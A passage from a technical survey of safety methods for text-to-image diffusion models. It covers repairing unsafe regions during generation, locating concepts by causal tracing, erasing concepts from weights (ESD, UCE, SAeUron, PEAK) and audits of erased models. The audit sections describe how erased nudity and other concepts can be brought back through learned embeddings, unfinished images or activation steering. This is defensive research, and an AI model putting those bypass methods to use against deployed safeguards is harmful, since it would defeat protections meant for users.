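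Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about FLUX.1-dev in *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*. They find that attention from the image to the text dominates only in about the first three of 28 steps, after which the image positions attend mostly to one another. They therefore locate and treat unsafe patches at the start. Both findings may hold, because the models and the signals differ. Yang and colleagues use attention outputs, as ConceptAttention does, instead of attention weights.

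A method called UVR first generates a few unsafe images and saves the attention output vectors for the exposed areas as "anchors". Two images supply 29 anchors. During a new run, UVR marks every patch whose average similarity to the anchors is high enough, then keeps only the main connected areas. In the early steps, it replaces 99.9% of the signal at those patches with random noise. The later steps fill in the patches based on the surrounding image.

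| Unsafe images | 854 sexual prompts from I2P | 1,039 adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, no protection | 207 | 449 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 46 | 220 |
| UVR | 40 | 97 |

On I2P, UVR was only slightly better than Safe Latent Diffusion, but on the adversarial prompts it left fewer than half as many unsafe images. Yang and colleagues report a 91% erase rate on the adversarial prompts, meaning that 91% of all 1,039 images were safe. The unprotected model already produced safe images for 57% of these prompts, so UVR reduced the number of unsafe images by 78%.

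UVR is also faster than Safe Latent Diffusion, which needs an extra prediction at every step. UVR took 25 seconds per image when it made a repair and 21 when it did not, compared with 31 for Safe Latent Diffusion and 19 for ordinary generation. Its detector wrongly marked nudity in 6% of images from ordinary captions and weapons in 18%. These error rates would be serious for a filter that refuses requests, but a false detection in UVR would usually alter only a patch of the image.

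*GuardPaint* (2026) also monitors generation and repairs unsafe regions. It adds a tournament between candidate repairs to reject those that damage the image.

### Better aim or stronger guidance

A repair that uses a map may work because the map finds the right region, or because the method changes that region more strongly. The cleanest test of the difference is in SafeCtrl, where Zhang and colleagues also applied the same trained repair to the whole image, without the map. They found that the map helped preserve the image but did not make it safer. NudeNet found 48 body parts without the map and 55 with it. Image quality was worse without the map, with an FID on I2P of 20.69 compared with 12.14, and the CLIP score was about one point lower.

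The results for Detect-and-Guide are harder to interpret because its maps determine both where the method changes the image and how strongly. Drift here is the FID between the images that the protected and unprotected models generate from ordinary captions, so lower is better.

| Version | Erase rate, I2P | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| SEGA alone | 86% | 33.47 |
| SEGA with the maps (full method) | 92% | 23.68 |
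| Full method without the area factor | 97% | 38.62 |
| Full method without the confidence factor | 54% | 15.94 |

Adding the maps improved the erase rate by six points and reduced the drift. The last two rows keep the maps but vary the guidance strength, and the erase rate ranges from 54% to 97%, so strength affects erasure much more than adding the maps does. The weakest version removed far less nudity than SEGA alone, even though it targeted the right region. As in SafeCtrl, the maps mainly help by letting the method apply strong guidance while changing less of the image.

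Kil, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ASCG*, tested the timing and location of the intervention separately. Their detector is an external classifier trained on latents, and a map shows which parts of the latent raise the classifier's nudity score. The table gives the share of Ring-A-Bell images that a vision-language model judged safe or only partly exposed, which was 21.5% without protection.

| | Guidance over the whole image | Guidance concentrated on the region |
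|---|---|---|
| At every step | 64.6% | 74.7% |
| Only when the detector responds | 67.1% | 83.5% |

Concentrating the guidance helped in both rows, which suggests that better targeting can also improve safety. But the method multiplies the guidance by a larger number inside the region than outside it, so stronger guidance may again explain part of the gain. The sample is also small. The published percentages are all consistent with a set of 79 images, in which the difference between 74.7% and 83.5% is seven images. On the two other sets of prompts, the full method beat whole-image guidance by about two and six percentage points.

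None of these ablations includes a mask of the same size and strength in the wrong place. If a misplaced mask removed nearly as much nudity, most of the benefit would come from disturbing the generation process rather than from using the map to place the mask.

### When the judges disagree

Whether a repair appears to work can depend on which model evaluates the images. According to the vision-language model, Kil and colleagues' method raised the share of acceptable Ring-A-Bell images from 21.5% to 83.5%. But NudeNet showed no improvement, flagging 68.4% of the images before the repair and 69.6% after it.

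Kil and colleagues argue that NudeNet wrongly flags swimwear and sports clothes, and that it passes images so damaged that no figure is recognisable. Both errors would favour a method that ruins pictures over one that dresses the figure. However, in their own measure they count partial exposure as a success, and 44.3% of the repaired images showed partial exposure, so an operator with a stricter policy would reject many of the repaired images.

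The results for Introspective Attention Modulation have a similar gap. After the repair, NudeNet found nudity in 39.6% of the I2P images, while the vision-language model classed only 1.7% as unsafe. Reductions measured by these two judges can't be compared with each other.

### What a successful repair says about attention

The attention map for "nude person" became useful only after training on outlined examples, which is evidence against trusting raw maps. Like a probe, the trained token shows only that the model's features contain information about nudity. The same limit applies to SafeCtrl's tokens and to the regressions in Introspective Attention Modulation.

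Like Wukong's category words, a trained token can be used to look for nudity that the prompt never mentions. This may be enough for a repair, but the token still has to recognise kinds of images that were missing from its training set. Detect-and-Guide missed many unsafe prompts in the comparison with CSTI.

Guidance methods reveal little about what caused the unsafe content, because they change the noise prediction and can override whatever produced it. UVR gives more direct evidence, since it also weakens the marked patches' attention to the text. When Yang and colleagues left out UVR's noise but kept the rest of the method, 39.4% of images from the adversarial nudity prompts were unsafe, compared with 43.2% without protection and 9.3% with the full method. Without the noise, the cartoon character Pikachu also still appeared in every image, but blood fell from 68% of images to 46%.

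Weakening attention to the text at the right patches therefore did little to reduce nudity, at least at the strength tested. The content may already have reached those patches, or it may arrive by another route, such as FLUX's pooled prompt vector. This could also explain why Azam and colleagues still found nudity in most images from the harder prompts, even though they replaced the attention weights throughout the model.

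## Locating a concept and erasing it from the weights

Repairs during generation leave the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who runs an open model can skip them. Concept erasure changes the weights so that the model no longer generates a chosen concept, such as nudity or one artist's style. To decide which weights to change, some researchers first look for where the model stores the concept. Others choose layers by trial and error, or because the mathematics is convenient there.

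### Causal tracing

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted causal tracing from research on language models. For a prompt that names Van Gogh, the method compares three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model generates the image normally and the program saves each layer's activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the embedding of "Van Gogh", and the style disappears.
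3. In the restored run, the program repeats the corrupted run but copies one layer's saved activations into it at every step.

If the style returns, that layer's activations are enough to bring it back. The researchers repeat the third run for every layer and score each image by its CLIP similarity to the original prompt. They set the cutoff using people's judgements of images from ten prompts for each attribute (objects, styles, colours and actions).

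In the U-Net, the layers that could restore an attribute were scattered, with more of them in the half that enlarges the latent, and they differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions. Most cross-attention layers restored nothing, but one in the middle of the network restored only actions.

The result was much simpler for the text encoder, which has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and an MLP (a small network that processes each token separately). For all four attributes, only the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject, could restore the image.

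Causal tracing tests whether a layer is enough to bring a concept back, but finding out whether the concept needs that layer takes a removal test. If ten layers can each restore a dog, the other nine can still do so after one is disabled. Because the causal tracing results in the U-Net are scattered across layers, editing a single layer there may not erase the concept.

The single site in the text encoder may also pass on information rather than store knowledge. CLIP's end token attends to the tokens before it, so a correction to "Gogh" in the first layer can affect the end token through all the layers that follow. A correction near the last layer comes after the end token has already incorporated information from the corrupted version. This explanation would fit the evidence that end tokens carry much of a prompt's meaning, but Basu and colleagues did not test it.

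To test whether the traced site was useful for editing, the researchers developed DiffQuickFix, which changes one matrix in the first self-attention layer so that the subject produces the output of a replacement phrase. The edit takes less than a second and lowered CLIP similarity to the erased concept about as much as slower fine-tuning methods did. The same edit in any of the other 11 self-attention layers left the concept in the images, so tracing had identified the right layer to edit.

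The result did not hold for newer models. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* found the single site in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 but not in SDXL, which has two CLIP encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses T5. About 5% of the layers in SDXL's U-Net could restore an attribute, and DeepFloyd's U-Net had no strong site. The single site seems to occur only when a model relies on one CLIP encoder.

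### Giving a few layers a different prompt

The same paper introduces LocoGen, another way to find a concept. It gives a few adjacent cross-attention layers a prompt without the concept and gives all the others the original prompt. For example, most layers might receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh" while the chosen few receive "a house in the style of a painting". The method tries every group of adjacent layers and looks for the smallest group for which this change removes the style.

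Two adjacent layers were enough to control an attribute in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and three to five of the 70 layers were enough in SDXL. Five people compared pairs of images made with and without the change and confirmed the expected difference 92.6% of the time.

This seems to contradict causal tracing, which found that most cross-attention layers had little effect. Both results can hold because the interventions differ. Causal tracing restores one cross-attention layer while the others still work from a corrupted prompt, and their output may outweigh the correction. In LocoGen, every layer receives a sensible prompt, so a small group can determine the style while the rest supply the scene. A concept's apparent location therefore depends partly on the method used to find it.

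A companion method, LocoEdit, edits the key and value matrices of the layers that LocoGen selects. It worked for styles, objects and facts (such as who the US president is) in several versions of Stable Diffusion, including SDXL. It failed on DeepFloyd, where even the controlling layers varied with the prompt and were different for "The British Monarch" and "The President of the United States". The edit changes only the subject's last token, but DeepFloyd's T5 text encoder uses bidirectional attention, so the tokens after the subject also carry information about it.

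### Erasure by fine-tuning

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, turned guidance away from a concept into a training target. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the concept's name and no images. It keeps a frozen copy of the model and trains a second copy to predict

ε* = ε∅ − η(εc − ε∅)

Here ε∅ is the frozen model's noise prediction without a prompt, εc is its prediction with the concept as the prompt, and η is the strength of the erasure. If ε∅ = 0.2 and εc = 0.3 for one entry of the latent, the target is 0.1 with η = 1 and −0.1 with η = 3. After 1,000 small updates, a prompt for the concept pushes the image away from it.

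ESD has two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains only the other layers of the U-Net. Gandikota and colleagues based this division on heat maps of two similar pictures of a car. Cross-attention's contribution depended on whether the prompt contained "car", but self-attention contributed to the car either way. They therefore recommend ESD-x for a named artist and ESD-u for nudity, which often appears without being requested. The heat maps guided the choice between these two groups of layers but did not identify particular layers within them.

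On the I2P prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and ESD-u with η = 1 produced 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose makers used 150,000 GPU-hours to retrain it on filtered images, still produced 417.

Stronger erasure removed somewhat more nudity but did much more damage. With η set to 1, 3 and 10, ESD-u removed 83%, 88% and 92% of the nudity, while a classifier's accuracy in recognising ordinary objects fell by 7%, 14% and 34%.

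Erasing one object also made the model worse at drawing others. When the team erased ten object classes one at a time, the share of images in which the classifier recognised the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on average, but the share for the other nine classes also fell, to 63.2%. Erasure was sometimes superficial. After the removal of "church", the model tended to leave out crosses but still drew the building, and the classifier recognised a church in 54.2% of the images. *CRCE* (2025) attributes such problems to ESD's training target, which does not account for related or unrelated concepts.

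### The closed-form edit

An editor can also calculate new weights directly. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which does this for the key and value matrices in cross-attention. These matrices are convenient to edit because all they do is multiply the text embeddings. The calculation takes less than a minute.

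Let W₀ be the original matrix and W the new one. The editor lists a set E of embeddings to change, a target output v*ᵢ for each of them, and a set P of embeddings to preserve. The best W minimises

J(W) = Σ_E ‖Wcᵢ − v*ᵢ‖² + Σ_P ‖Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ‖²

The first sum measures how far the erased concepts are from their targets, and the second measures how far the preserved concepts have moved. The derivative of ‖Wc − v‖² with respect to W is 2(Wc − v)cᵀ. Setting the total derivative to zero and dividing by 2 gives

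Σ_E (Wcᵢ − v*ᵢ)cᵢᵀ + Σ_P (Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ)cⱼᵀ = 0

Collecting the terms that contain W on the left gives

W(Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ) = Σ_E v*ᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ

If A is the sum in brackets and B is the right-hand side, the solution is W = BA⁻¹. Since J is a sum of squares, this W minimizes it.

A has an inverse only if the listed embeddings span the whole embedding space, which has 768 dimensions in Stable Diffusion 1, so a short list is not enough. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes a third term in the objective that guarantees an inverse. For example, a penalty of λ‖W − W₀‖² adds λI to A and λW₀ to B, where I is the identity matrix. The penalty also discourages changes in directions that neither list covers.

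### A two-dimensional example

Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions and W₀ is the identity matrix, so every embedding passes through unchanged. The editor wants to send the unsafe concept (1, 0) to zero and preserve (0, 1). Then

A = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 1]

B = [0 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1] = [0 0; 0 1]

where a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix. Since A is the identity, W = B. The new matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 0) and leaves (0, 1) alone, so both goals are met exactly.

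A related prompt at (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8). The edit removes the prompt's entire component along the first axis, whether or not that component was unsafe. If "nude" and "swimming" both lie partly along that axis, erasing "nude" also weakens "swimming".

Adding the related prompt to the preserved set doesn't solve the problem. The least-squares solution becomes

W = [0.18 0.24; 0 1]

The related prompt now gives (0.3, 0.8), recovering only half of what it had lost. The unsafe concept gives (0.18, 0), so it is no longer fully erased, and the preserved concept shifts to (0.24, 1). No matrix can meet all three requirements, because the related prompt, (0.6, 0.8), is 0.6 times the unsafe concept plus 0.8 times the preserved one, and a matrix must combine their outputs in the same proportions.

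Real embeddings have many more dimensions, so concepts can overlap less, but an editor still can't list every harmless concept that shares a direction with an unsafe one. In practice, UCE also maps "nudity" to the output for an empty prompt instead of to zero.

### What closed-form editing costs

UCE did better than ESD-u at erasing the ten object classes. Average recognition of the erased class fell to 2.6%, and recognition of the others rose slightly, from 78.2% to 79.8%, even though the editors had listed nothing to preserve. UCE was weaker on nudity, reducing detections by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u in the same test. The original ESD experiments reported an 83% reduction, so percentages from the two papers are not directly comparable.

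Erasing more concepts does more damage to the model. With 100 artists erased, the CLIP score on ordinary captions was 30.08, compared with 31.32 for the original model, and FID was nearly unchanged. With 500 erased, the CLIP score fell to 21.06 and FID rose from 14.49 to 72.40, even though Gandikota and colleagues preserved the other artists on a list of 1,000. They suggest that the model needs a critical mass of artists to generate good images of any kind.

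UCE edits all the cross-attention layers because the text enters the U-Net there. It did not use causal tracing to choose them. Tracing would have given a reason to avoid these layers, since most could not restore a concept on their own, but changing all of them can block a word even if no single layer is enough to carry it.

### Subspaces of the value and output path

Bae and colleagues chose what to remove by analyzing cross-attention in more detail. In each attention head, the value matrix and an output matrix turn a text embedding into an update to the image features. The team multiplied the two matrices and applied singular value decomposition, which splits the product into components. Each component projects the text embedding onto one direction u, multiplies the result by a strength σ, and adds it to the image features along one direction.

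They then compared pairs of prompts with and without the concept, such as "a mountain" and the same prompt in Van Gogh's style. A component's relevance is the size of

σ(⟨c_concept, u⟩ − ⟨c_base, u⟩)

where the angle brackets measure how far each prompt's averaged embedding points along u. If σ = 2 and the two projections are 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 1.0. A stronger component with σ = 5 and projections of 0.52 and 0.50 scores only 0.1, because it responds almost equally to both prompts. To remove nudity, the team set the top 20% of components to zero.

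The components had a recognisable meaning. In the two heads that responded most to nudity, the words in CLIP's vocabulary closest to the components included "nude", "naked" and "topless". The table gives the percentage of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in which NudeNet found nudity. The Ring-A-Bell column averages three versions of that attack.

| Method | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
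| No protection | 25.0% | 68.1% | 93.3% |
| ESD | 13.0% | 24.8% | 76.8% |
| UCE | 8.1% | 41.0% | 20.7% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 2.3% | 7.7% | 11.9% |
| Components set to zero | 4.2% | 17.6% | 35.8% |

Setting components to zero beat ESD on all three sets and UCE on two of them, but the strong version of Safe Latent Diffusion, which uses no map of the network, removed more nudity than any of these methods. The table also doesn't include a comparison with zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen components. The study clearly used interpretation to choose which components to edit, but without that comparison we can't tell how much that helped.

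A fifth of all components is a large share, and some of them affect more than nudity. When the team generated images using only the nudity components, they got complete human figures with their surroundings. The components for an artist's style gave patterns without a scene. Removing the nudity components sometimes put clothes on the figure and sometimes left an empty scene. Quality could deteriorate when the team removed more than 30%.

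### SAeUron

A sparse autoencoder offers a finer division of the model's activations. For an activation vector x it computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder W_enc turns x into a list of feature values, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder W_dec rebuilds an approximation of x from those k features. Each feature adds its own direction to the result, so an editor can change one feature's contribution without changing the others.

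In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained two such networks on the output of cross-attention blocks in Stable Diffusion 1.5, one for objects and one for styles. They chose the blocks partly by trial and error and partly from earlier localisation studies, which had linked different blocks to different attributes. The training data came from 81,600 prompts and all 50 denoising steps.

To select features for a concept, SAeUron scores each feature by its share of the total activation on prompts with the concept minus its share on prompts without it. A feature that accounts for 6% of the activation on pictures of dogs and 0.5% on other pictures scores 0.055. Most features score close to zero. The method selected an average of only 1.9 features per object.

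During generation, SAeUron changes a selected feature only where its value f is above its usual average. It replaces f with

γ · μ · f

where μ is the feature's average value on images of the concept and γ is negative. With γ = −1, μ = 2 and f = 3, the new value is −6. The method therefore pushes the image away from the concept instead of merely withholding it.

Heat maps of the selected features covered the right objects and styles, but this alone does not show that the features were specific to them. Cywiński and Deja also trained a simple classifier to identify the object from the feature values. It did well with the selected features, but it also did much better than chance with randomly chosen features.

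The main test used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects. "Removed" is the share of images in which a classifier no longer recognised the erased concept. "Others kept" is the classifier's accuracy on other concepts of the same type, and the last column for each task is its accuracy on the other type (objects when a style was erased, styles when an object was). SalUn is a fine-tuning method that uses gradients to choose which weights to change.

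| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| SAeUron | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |

SAeUron was the best of ten methods on styles. On objects it came second to SalUn, which removed slightly more and did much less harm. Surprisingly, UCE kept only 39.4% on other objects in this benchmark, although it had improved their recognition in its own tests. The benchmark uses a model fine-tuned on its own small set of objects and styles, which may make edits interfere with one another more. Evidently, an erasure method's side effects on one model and set of concepts don't reliably predict its side effects on another.

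SAeUron slows generation by about 10%. Like the other repairs made during generation, it leaves the weights unchanged.

### PEAK

In *PEAK*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder to train the model, then discard the autoencoder. They wrote 100 pairs of prompts that differed mainly in nudity, such as "A photo of a naked woman, hyperrealistic 8k" and the same prompt without "naked". A feature's score is its average activation multiplied by the share of steps at which it is among the strongest features. PEAK selects features that score highly on the nude prompts but not on the paired prompts. For nudity, it selected seven of 1,280 features.

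It then fine-tunes the cross-attention weights for 100 updates, minimising

L = L_erase + λ L_preserve

The first term is the average squared activation of the seven features. The second is the average squared change in all other features compared with the original model, and λ is 0.02. Without the second term, NudeNet detected no nudity, but the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 26.63 to 16.64.

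The next table compares PEAK with other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Detections are the body parts that NudeNet found in images generated from the I2P prompts. AdvUn is a version of ESD that adds training against attacks.

| Method | Detections | CLIP score, ordinary captions | FID, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 582 | 26.63 | – |
| UCE | 138 | 26.32 | 46.21 |
| ESD | 70 | 25.64 | 47.46 |
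| AdvUn | 21 | 23.96 | 49.11 |
| PEAK | 6 | 26.46 | 41.59 |

PEAK removed the most nudity of these methods and changed ordinary images the least. ESD did better than UCE in this comparison, but UCE did better on I2P in the test by Bae and colleagues. The two teams may have used different versions of ESD.

Armpits (115), bellies (132) and feet (17) make up 45% of the 582 detections. PEAK reduced these to two detections, both of feet. An operator who allows swimwear or sports clothes might consider part of that reduction a side effect, and tests on ordinary captions might not reveal it.

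PEAK includes a control that many studies lack. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the training with seven random features, NudeNet found 619 body parts in the I2P images, slightly more than with the original model. Removing nudity from these images therefore depended on which features were chosen. The choice mattered less against the MMA-Diffusion attack, where training on random features cut the number of successes from 965 to 470 out of 1,000. Some of the apparent protection against those prompts may come simply from disturbing the model, whichever features are used.

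They also switched off groups of features without changing the weights. Switching off three features linked to breasts reduced breast detections from 283 to 7, but it also reduced armpit detections from 115 to 38 and belly detections from 132 to 52. The features causally affect nudity, but they don't cleanly separate one body part from another. For violence, the evidence is a set of example images in which suppressing selected features removed blood and left the scene mostly intact.

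PEAK's advantage was smaller on other concepts. After each method erased Snoopy, a classifier recognised the character in none of PEAK's images and 0.38% of UCE's, and both methods kept about 95% accuracy on other characters. PEAK and UCE left similar amounts of Van Gogh's style (13.7% and 14.0%), but PEAK kept 81.6% accuracy on other styles, compared with 73.3% for UCE.

### Erasure in FLUX-type models

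Fine-tuning is the easiest of these approaches to transfer to rectified-flow models. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of ESD for these models that uses predicted velocity in place of predicted noise. This version also penalises attention to the concept's tokens and adds a second training objective to preserve unrelated concepts. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) instead treats erasure in these models as a reward-maximisation problem.

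Closed-form edits such as UCE are harder to apply to FLUX.1. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE can work in any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. FLUX.1 has linear projections, but UCE's derivation also assumes a fixed embedding c for each concept. FLUX.1 is a diffusion transformer, so it keeps updating its text vectors. After the first block, the vector for "nudity" depends on the picture and the denoising step, so there is no single c to put into the equations.

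Two other features of FLUX.1 could let a concept survive an edit that changes only the last token's keys and values. The model uses T5, the type of encoder on which LocoEdit failed, and it receives a pooled prompt vector that bypasses attention.

Sparse autoencoders don't need a separate cross-attention layer, because they can take activations from any block as input. To apply PEAK to FLUX.1-dev, Jiang and colleagues switched off one transformer block at a time and chose block 35, whose removal affected objects most. They show successful examples for FLUX.1-dev and SDXL but give no success rates or measures of harm. In Azam and colleagues' tests on FLUX, erasure methods did worse than the attention repair.

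### Whether the location predicts the best edit

In some direct comparisons, localisation was a good guide to where to edit. DiffQuickFix worked only in the text-encoder layer that causal tracing had identified, and *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization* reports that editing the layers LocoGen selected worked better than editing every cross-attention layer.

Other methods have succeeded by editing layers that causal tracing would have ruled out. UCE, ESD-x and PEAK all change cross-attention in the U-Net, where most layers could not restore a concept. *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) edits several MLP layers of the text encoder, although the only causal site identified by tracing in the encoder was a self-attention layer. Editing a layer, or several like it, may therefore work even if that layer alone cannot restore the concept.

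Researchers also disagree about ESD's advice to remove nudity by editing weights outside cross-attention. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) argues that this is unnecessary and suggests that ESD-x may do poorly on nudity because of its training target. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) favors ESD-x because it harms other concepts less. It also cites AdvUn's finding that erasure in the text encoder resists attacks best.

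PEAK's experiments help with this disagreement because they keep the training objective the same and vary only the weights that it changes.

| Weights changed | Detections, I2P | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention keys and values | 12 | 25.68 | 47.23 |
| All cross-attention weights | 6 | 26.46 | 41.59 |
| Everything except cross-attention | 18 | 26.50 | 34.97 |
| The whole U-Net | 14 | 26.56 | 35.94 |

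All four choices removed at least 96% of the detections. Changing all the cross-attention weights removed the most, which supports the critics of ESD's advice. However, the two versions that trained other layers had better FID, the opposite of the pattern reported for ESD. The choice of features mattered far more, since random features removed no detections. PEAK reads its features from a single block but changes cross-attention weights throughout the U-Net, so it uses localisation to identify what to suppress and training to find where the weights must change.

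## Auditing models after erasure

Most tests of concept erasure count how many of the edited model's images still show the concept when the prompt names or implies it. A low count may mean that the model can no longer draw the concept, or only that the prompt no longer triggers it. UCE could easily have the second effect, because it changes only the U-Net matrices that process the prompt.

How much the difference matters depends on how people can access the model. A service that accepts only text and keeps its weights private mainly needs to block the text route. A service that also lets users upload pictures has more routes to block, and a developer who releases the weights can't control which ones people use.

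### Avoidance and removal

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two outcomes of erasure, guidance-based avoidance and destruction-based removal. In avoidance, the edit disrupts the guidance toward the concept, but the model can still draw it. In removal, the edit makes the model unlikely to draw the concept, whatever the input. A model that only avoids churches should still draw one when something other than the word "church" guides it toward one.

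They tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects and three artists' styles. Three of the methods were UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u. The other four were:

- **Gradient ascent**, which trains the model to do worse on pictures of the concept.
- **Task vectors**, which train a copy to draw the concept more readily and then move the original weights the opposite way.
- **RECE**, which repeats a closed-form edit on embeddings that still produce the concept.
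- **STEREO**, which searches for prompts that get past the erasure and then trains against them.

The table shows the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, for three kinds of input. The learned embedding comes from example pictures and replaces the concept's name. The unfinished image comes from the original model. The last column shows the recognition rate for unerased concepts.

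| Method | Concept's name | Learned embedding | Unfinished image | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 70.4% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 52.2% |

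All seven methods look successful when the prompt is the concept's name, but their results differ sharply on the other inputs. UCE, ESD-x and RECE seem to have blocked little more than the name. The most resistant methods also did the most damage to other concepts, so some of their low figures may reflect general harm. A model that draws only half of ordinary objects recognisably will often fail to draw the erased one too.

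Some of these tests also give the model visual information about the concept. In one, the model fills a hole in the middle of a picture of the concept. The classifier recognised the concept in 62–69% of the results for every edited model, but the hole covered only about 19% of the picture, so most of the original was still visible. An unfinished image also contains information about the concept, but the near-zero results for gradient ascent show that this information doesn't guarantee the concept's return.

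A test that changes only the sampling path is cleaner, because it adds no information about the concept. When Lu and colleagues ran such a test, the concept returned in 22–31% of cases for UCE, ESD-u and ESD-x, but they kept the best of 24 attempts each time. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of test on another set of edited models, where the concept returned in 4% of cases with one attempt and in 39% with the best of 24.

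In the published version of their study, Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. The results support this for UCE and the two forms of ESD. The study's 13 concepts include everyday ones such as churches and golf balls but no nudity or violence, so the results don't directly cover unsafe content.

### A sparse-autoencoder audit

Shi and colleagues compared activations inside the original and edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used six erasure methods: ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, SPEED, MACE and SDErasure. Their 13 concepts were nudity, four objects, four artists' styles, and four copyrighted characters or logos, which makes 78 combinations of method and concept.

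The audit uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a photo of a cat on a busy city sidewalk" and the same prompt with "dog" in place of "cat". It records the outputs of the U-Net's blocks at ten of the 50 steps, in the pass that uses the prompt. Of 38 blocks, it keeps the three where the original model responds most to the concept. It then trains a sparse autoencoder for each of these blocks on the original model's activations alone, and applies the autoencoders to the activations of both the original and the erased model.

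Each feature gets two scores:

A = |m| / s

R = m′ / m, limited to the range from 0 to 1

Here m is the feature's average difference between the two prompts in the original model, s is how much that difference varies across prompts and seeds, and m′ is the average difference in the edited model. A is high when the feature responds consistently to the concept, and R is high when the response remains after erasure. If m is 0.8, s is 0.2 and m′ is 0.08, then A is 0.8/0.2 = 4 and R is 0.08/0.8 = 0.1. To find the features that the edit weakened most, the audit ranks them by A(1 − R), which is 3.6 in this example, and selects the top ten in each block.

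Finally, the audit adds the original model's average differences for the 30 selected features to the edited model's activations during generation. The weights, prompt and starting noise stay the same. As a control, the audit adds the same values to randomly chosen features. Shi and colleagues count a concept as restored if a detector finds it at least 20 percentage points more often than in the control and the difference is significant in a paired statistical test.

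### What came back

Even before the audit's interventions, the edited model still drew the concept from an ordinary prompt in 21% of the 15,600 combinations of prompt, seed and method. As a result, 11 of the 78 pairings of method and concept had too few successful erasures to audit. One of the 11 was SDErasure with nudity, although that method's developers also report a broader edit for explicit content.

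The audit restored the concept in 40 of the other 67 combinations, using whichever of two rules for choosing blocks worked better. It succeeded in 26 of 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but only 14 of 39 for styles and copyrighted material. Nudity returned in all five models that could be tested. The detector found it in 48–77% of their test images, compared with at most 6% in the control.

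| Method | Layers changed | Concepts audited | Concepts restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Cross-attention | 13 | 9 |
| ESD-x | Cross-attention | 13 | 8 |
| SDErasure | Cross-attention | 10 | 7 |
| MACE | Cross-attention | 12 | 7 |
| SPEED | Cross-attention | 6 | 4 |
| ESD-u | All other types of layer | 13 | 5 |

Concepts returned in 35 of the 54 combinations where the edit changed only cross-attention, and in five of the 13 that used ESD-u, which changes other layers. This fits the pattern Lu and colleagues found. But one of the five involved nudity, the concept for which ESD's developers recommend ESD-u, so changing other layers doesn't guarantee removal either.

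### Features that still respond

A feature that still separates cat prompts from dog prompts after erasure seems to be leftover knowledge of cats. If so, an auditor might be able to predict whether an erased concept will return by counting such features. Shi and colleagues tested this by repeating the audit with the features that scored highest on A × R, which respond to the concept and survive the edit.

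| Features | Average share of images with the concept | Concepts restored, of 67 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened by the edit | 22% | 22 |
| Still responding after the edit | 4% | 3 |

These figures come from the less successful of the two rules for choosing blocks. Random features gave about 2%, so the surviving features did little to bring the concept back. Their activity is also a poor warning of the concept's return, because they were already active in the edited model, which did not draw it.

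The success of the weakened features is also hard to interpret because their values come from the original model. In an early version of the audit, Shi and colleagues used the cat features on 40 prompts for dogs. A detector found cats in 29 of the images, compared with two without the intervention and three with random features. The added signal can thus produce a cat even when the prompt asks for a dog. The edited model can still turn the signal into a cat, but this doesn't show that it has kept the information needed to produce the signal. Shi and colleagues leave open how much information about the concept remains.

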